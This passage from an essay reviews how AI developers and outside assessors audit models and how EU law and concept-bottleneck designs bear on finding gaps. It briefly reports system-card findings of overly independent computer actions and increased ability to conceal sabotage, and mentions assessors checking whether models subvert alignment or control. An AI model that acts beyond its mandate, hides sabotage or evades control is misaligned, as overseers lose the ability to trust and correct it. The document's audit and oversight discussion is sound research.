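Developers of the most capable models publish system cards, long documents that describe a model and how it was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports on automated behavioural audits covering thousands of transcripts, a review of the training data, pilot use inside and outside the company, and tests by three outside organisations. Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features and other tools to examine specific behaviours, such as answering in the wrong language. It found that misaligned behaviour was about as rare overall as in the previous model, but that overly independent action on computers and the ability to conceal sabotage had increased.

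Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, goes further in some respects. It describes large-scale monitoring of activations during training, and a 24-hour alignment review before staff could widely use an early version. Anthropic admits that it found problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally. It also warns that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

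These audits can turn up surprises, but they mainly look for bad behaviour, such as deception or destructive actions. Neither card has a section that compares the model's categories with an outside list or estimates how many types of failure remain undiscovered. This omission is partly justified, because the hospital's network has one task, whereas nobody can list every distinction a general-purpose model might need. A developer could still list the distinctions needed for a particular use, such as medical advice.

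### What outside assessors may inspect

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the previous terms. They had access only to the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication.

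Reviewers with greater access can disagree with a developer on points that matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Others can't easily check such work. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, accepted on the company's behalf that its redactions make verification hard.

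OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a narrower assignment:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, according to the plan quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
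- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it can see models' raw reasoning but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models subvert attempts to align or control them.
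- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

METR's assignment is the closest to a search without hypotheses, and Transluce's is the closest to a check for what the tests leave out. But both concern alignment, so an assessor could complete either one without checking whether a model recognises a notice of death.

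Access to staff helps assessors find omissions, as it would at the hospital. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to staff who have not been approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

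### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to identify gaps in their data that would prevent compliance, and to work out how to address those gaps. They must also analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The Act expects them to use data collected after the system is on the market to assess other risks, which is too late for an examination before deployment.

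These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital's system could fall into the first group if it counted as emergency triage, or the second if it counted as a medical device. If it only sorted administrative messages, it might fall into neither.

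Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four listed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying further risks and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations. However, the code concerns risks on the scale of society, so a model's mishandling of messages from bereaved families would be unlikely to qualify.

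The Mythos card shows how a list can shape testing. The risk areas that it names for outside testers are the same four.

### Steps that published audits leave out

Published audits include parts of the sequence. System cards report tests of behaviour and sometimes of internals, and OpenAI replays old conversations to search for new failures. Anthropic's policy also requires re-examination when the company releases a significantly more capable model, because it must then publish a new discussion of risk.

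No published audit of a trained model appears to have built its reference list with the people the system affects, attached a consequence to every category including "other", or estimated how many needed concepts are still missing. None appears to have used guide words either, though researchers outside the companies have applied hazard analysis to AI. Mylius found in 2025 that frontier developers did not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying hazards. Some may do more internally than they publish.

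Most of the missing steps are cheap, at least for a system like the hospital's. They mainly take staff time and don't depend on progress in interpretability. But nobody has shown that they would find more gaps than ordinary testing. The experiment with deliberately removed concepts could test this.

### Designing concepts in advance

Shani proposes avoiding part of the problem by building explicit concepts into models instead of trying to recover concepts from finished ones. Developers could introduce these concepts at several stages, each with different drawbacks.

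| Where the concepts enter | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective, so that the model predicts a meaning instead of an exact word | Comparatively cheap, with some gains in robustness | The model's workings stay opaque |
| The architecture, as components that stand for concepts | People can find and edit each concept directly | Developers have to change the model itself |
| The generation of answers, after training | The model needs little change | Answers take longer |
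| Analysis of a finished model | No change to the model | The weakest guarantee that the concepts found are really there |

With a concept bottleneck model, the hospital's labels would depend only on listed concepts such as "names a drug" and "reports a symptom". An examiner could read the list in a minute and see that it has no entry for a death. Finding the same gap in an ordinary network might take a probe or 50 hours of reading.

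But someone still has to notice the missing entry, and overlooking it could do more damage in a bottleneck model. An ordinary network might learn some trace of the difference between a death and a cancellation, which later training could strengthen, whereas a strict bottleneck discards whatever its list doesn't cover. This is the danger Shani warns about when boundaries are fixed too early.

A model with explicit concepts can also combine them incorrectly. The hospital's list could include "written by a relative" and "mentions a death", and the model might still fail to infer that the patient is the one who died. Shani notes that no shared benchmark compares the different designs, so developers can't yet tell which of these drawbacks are worth accepting.
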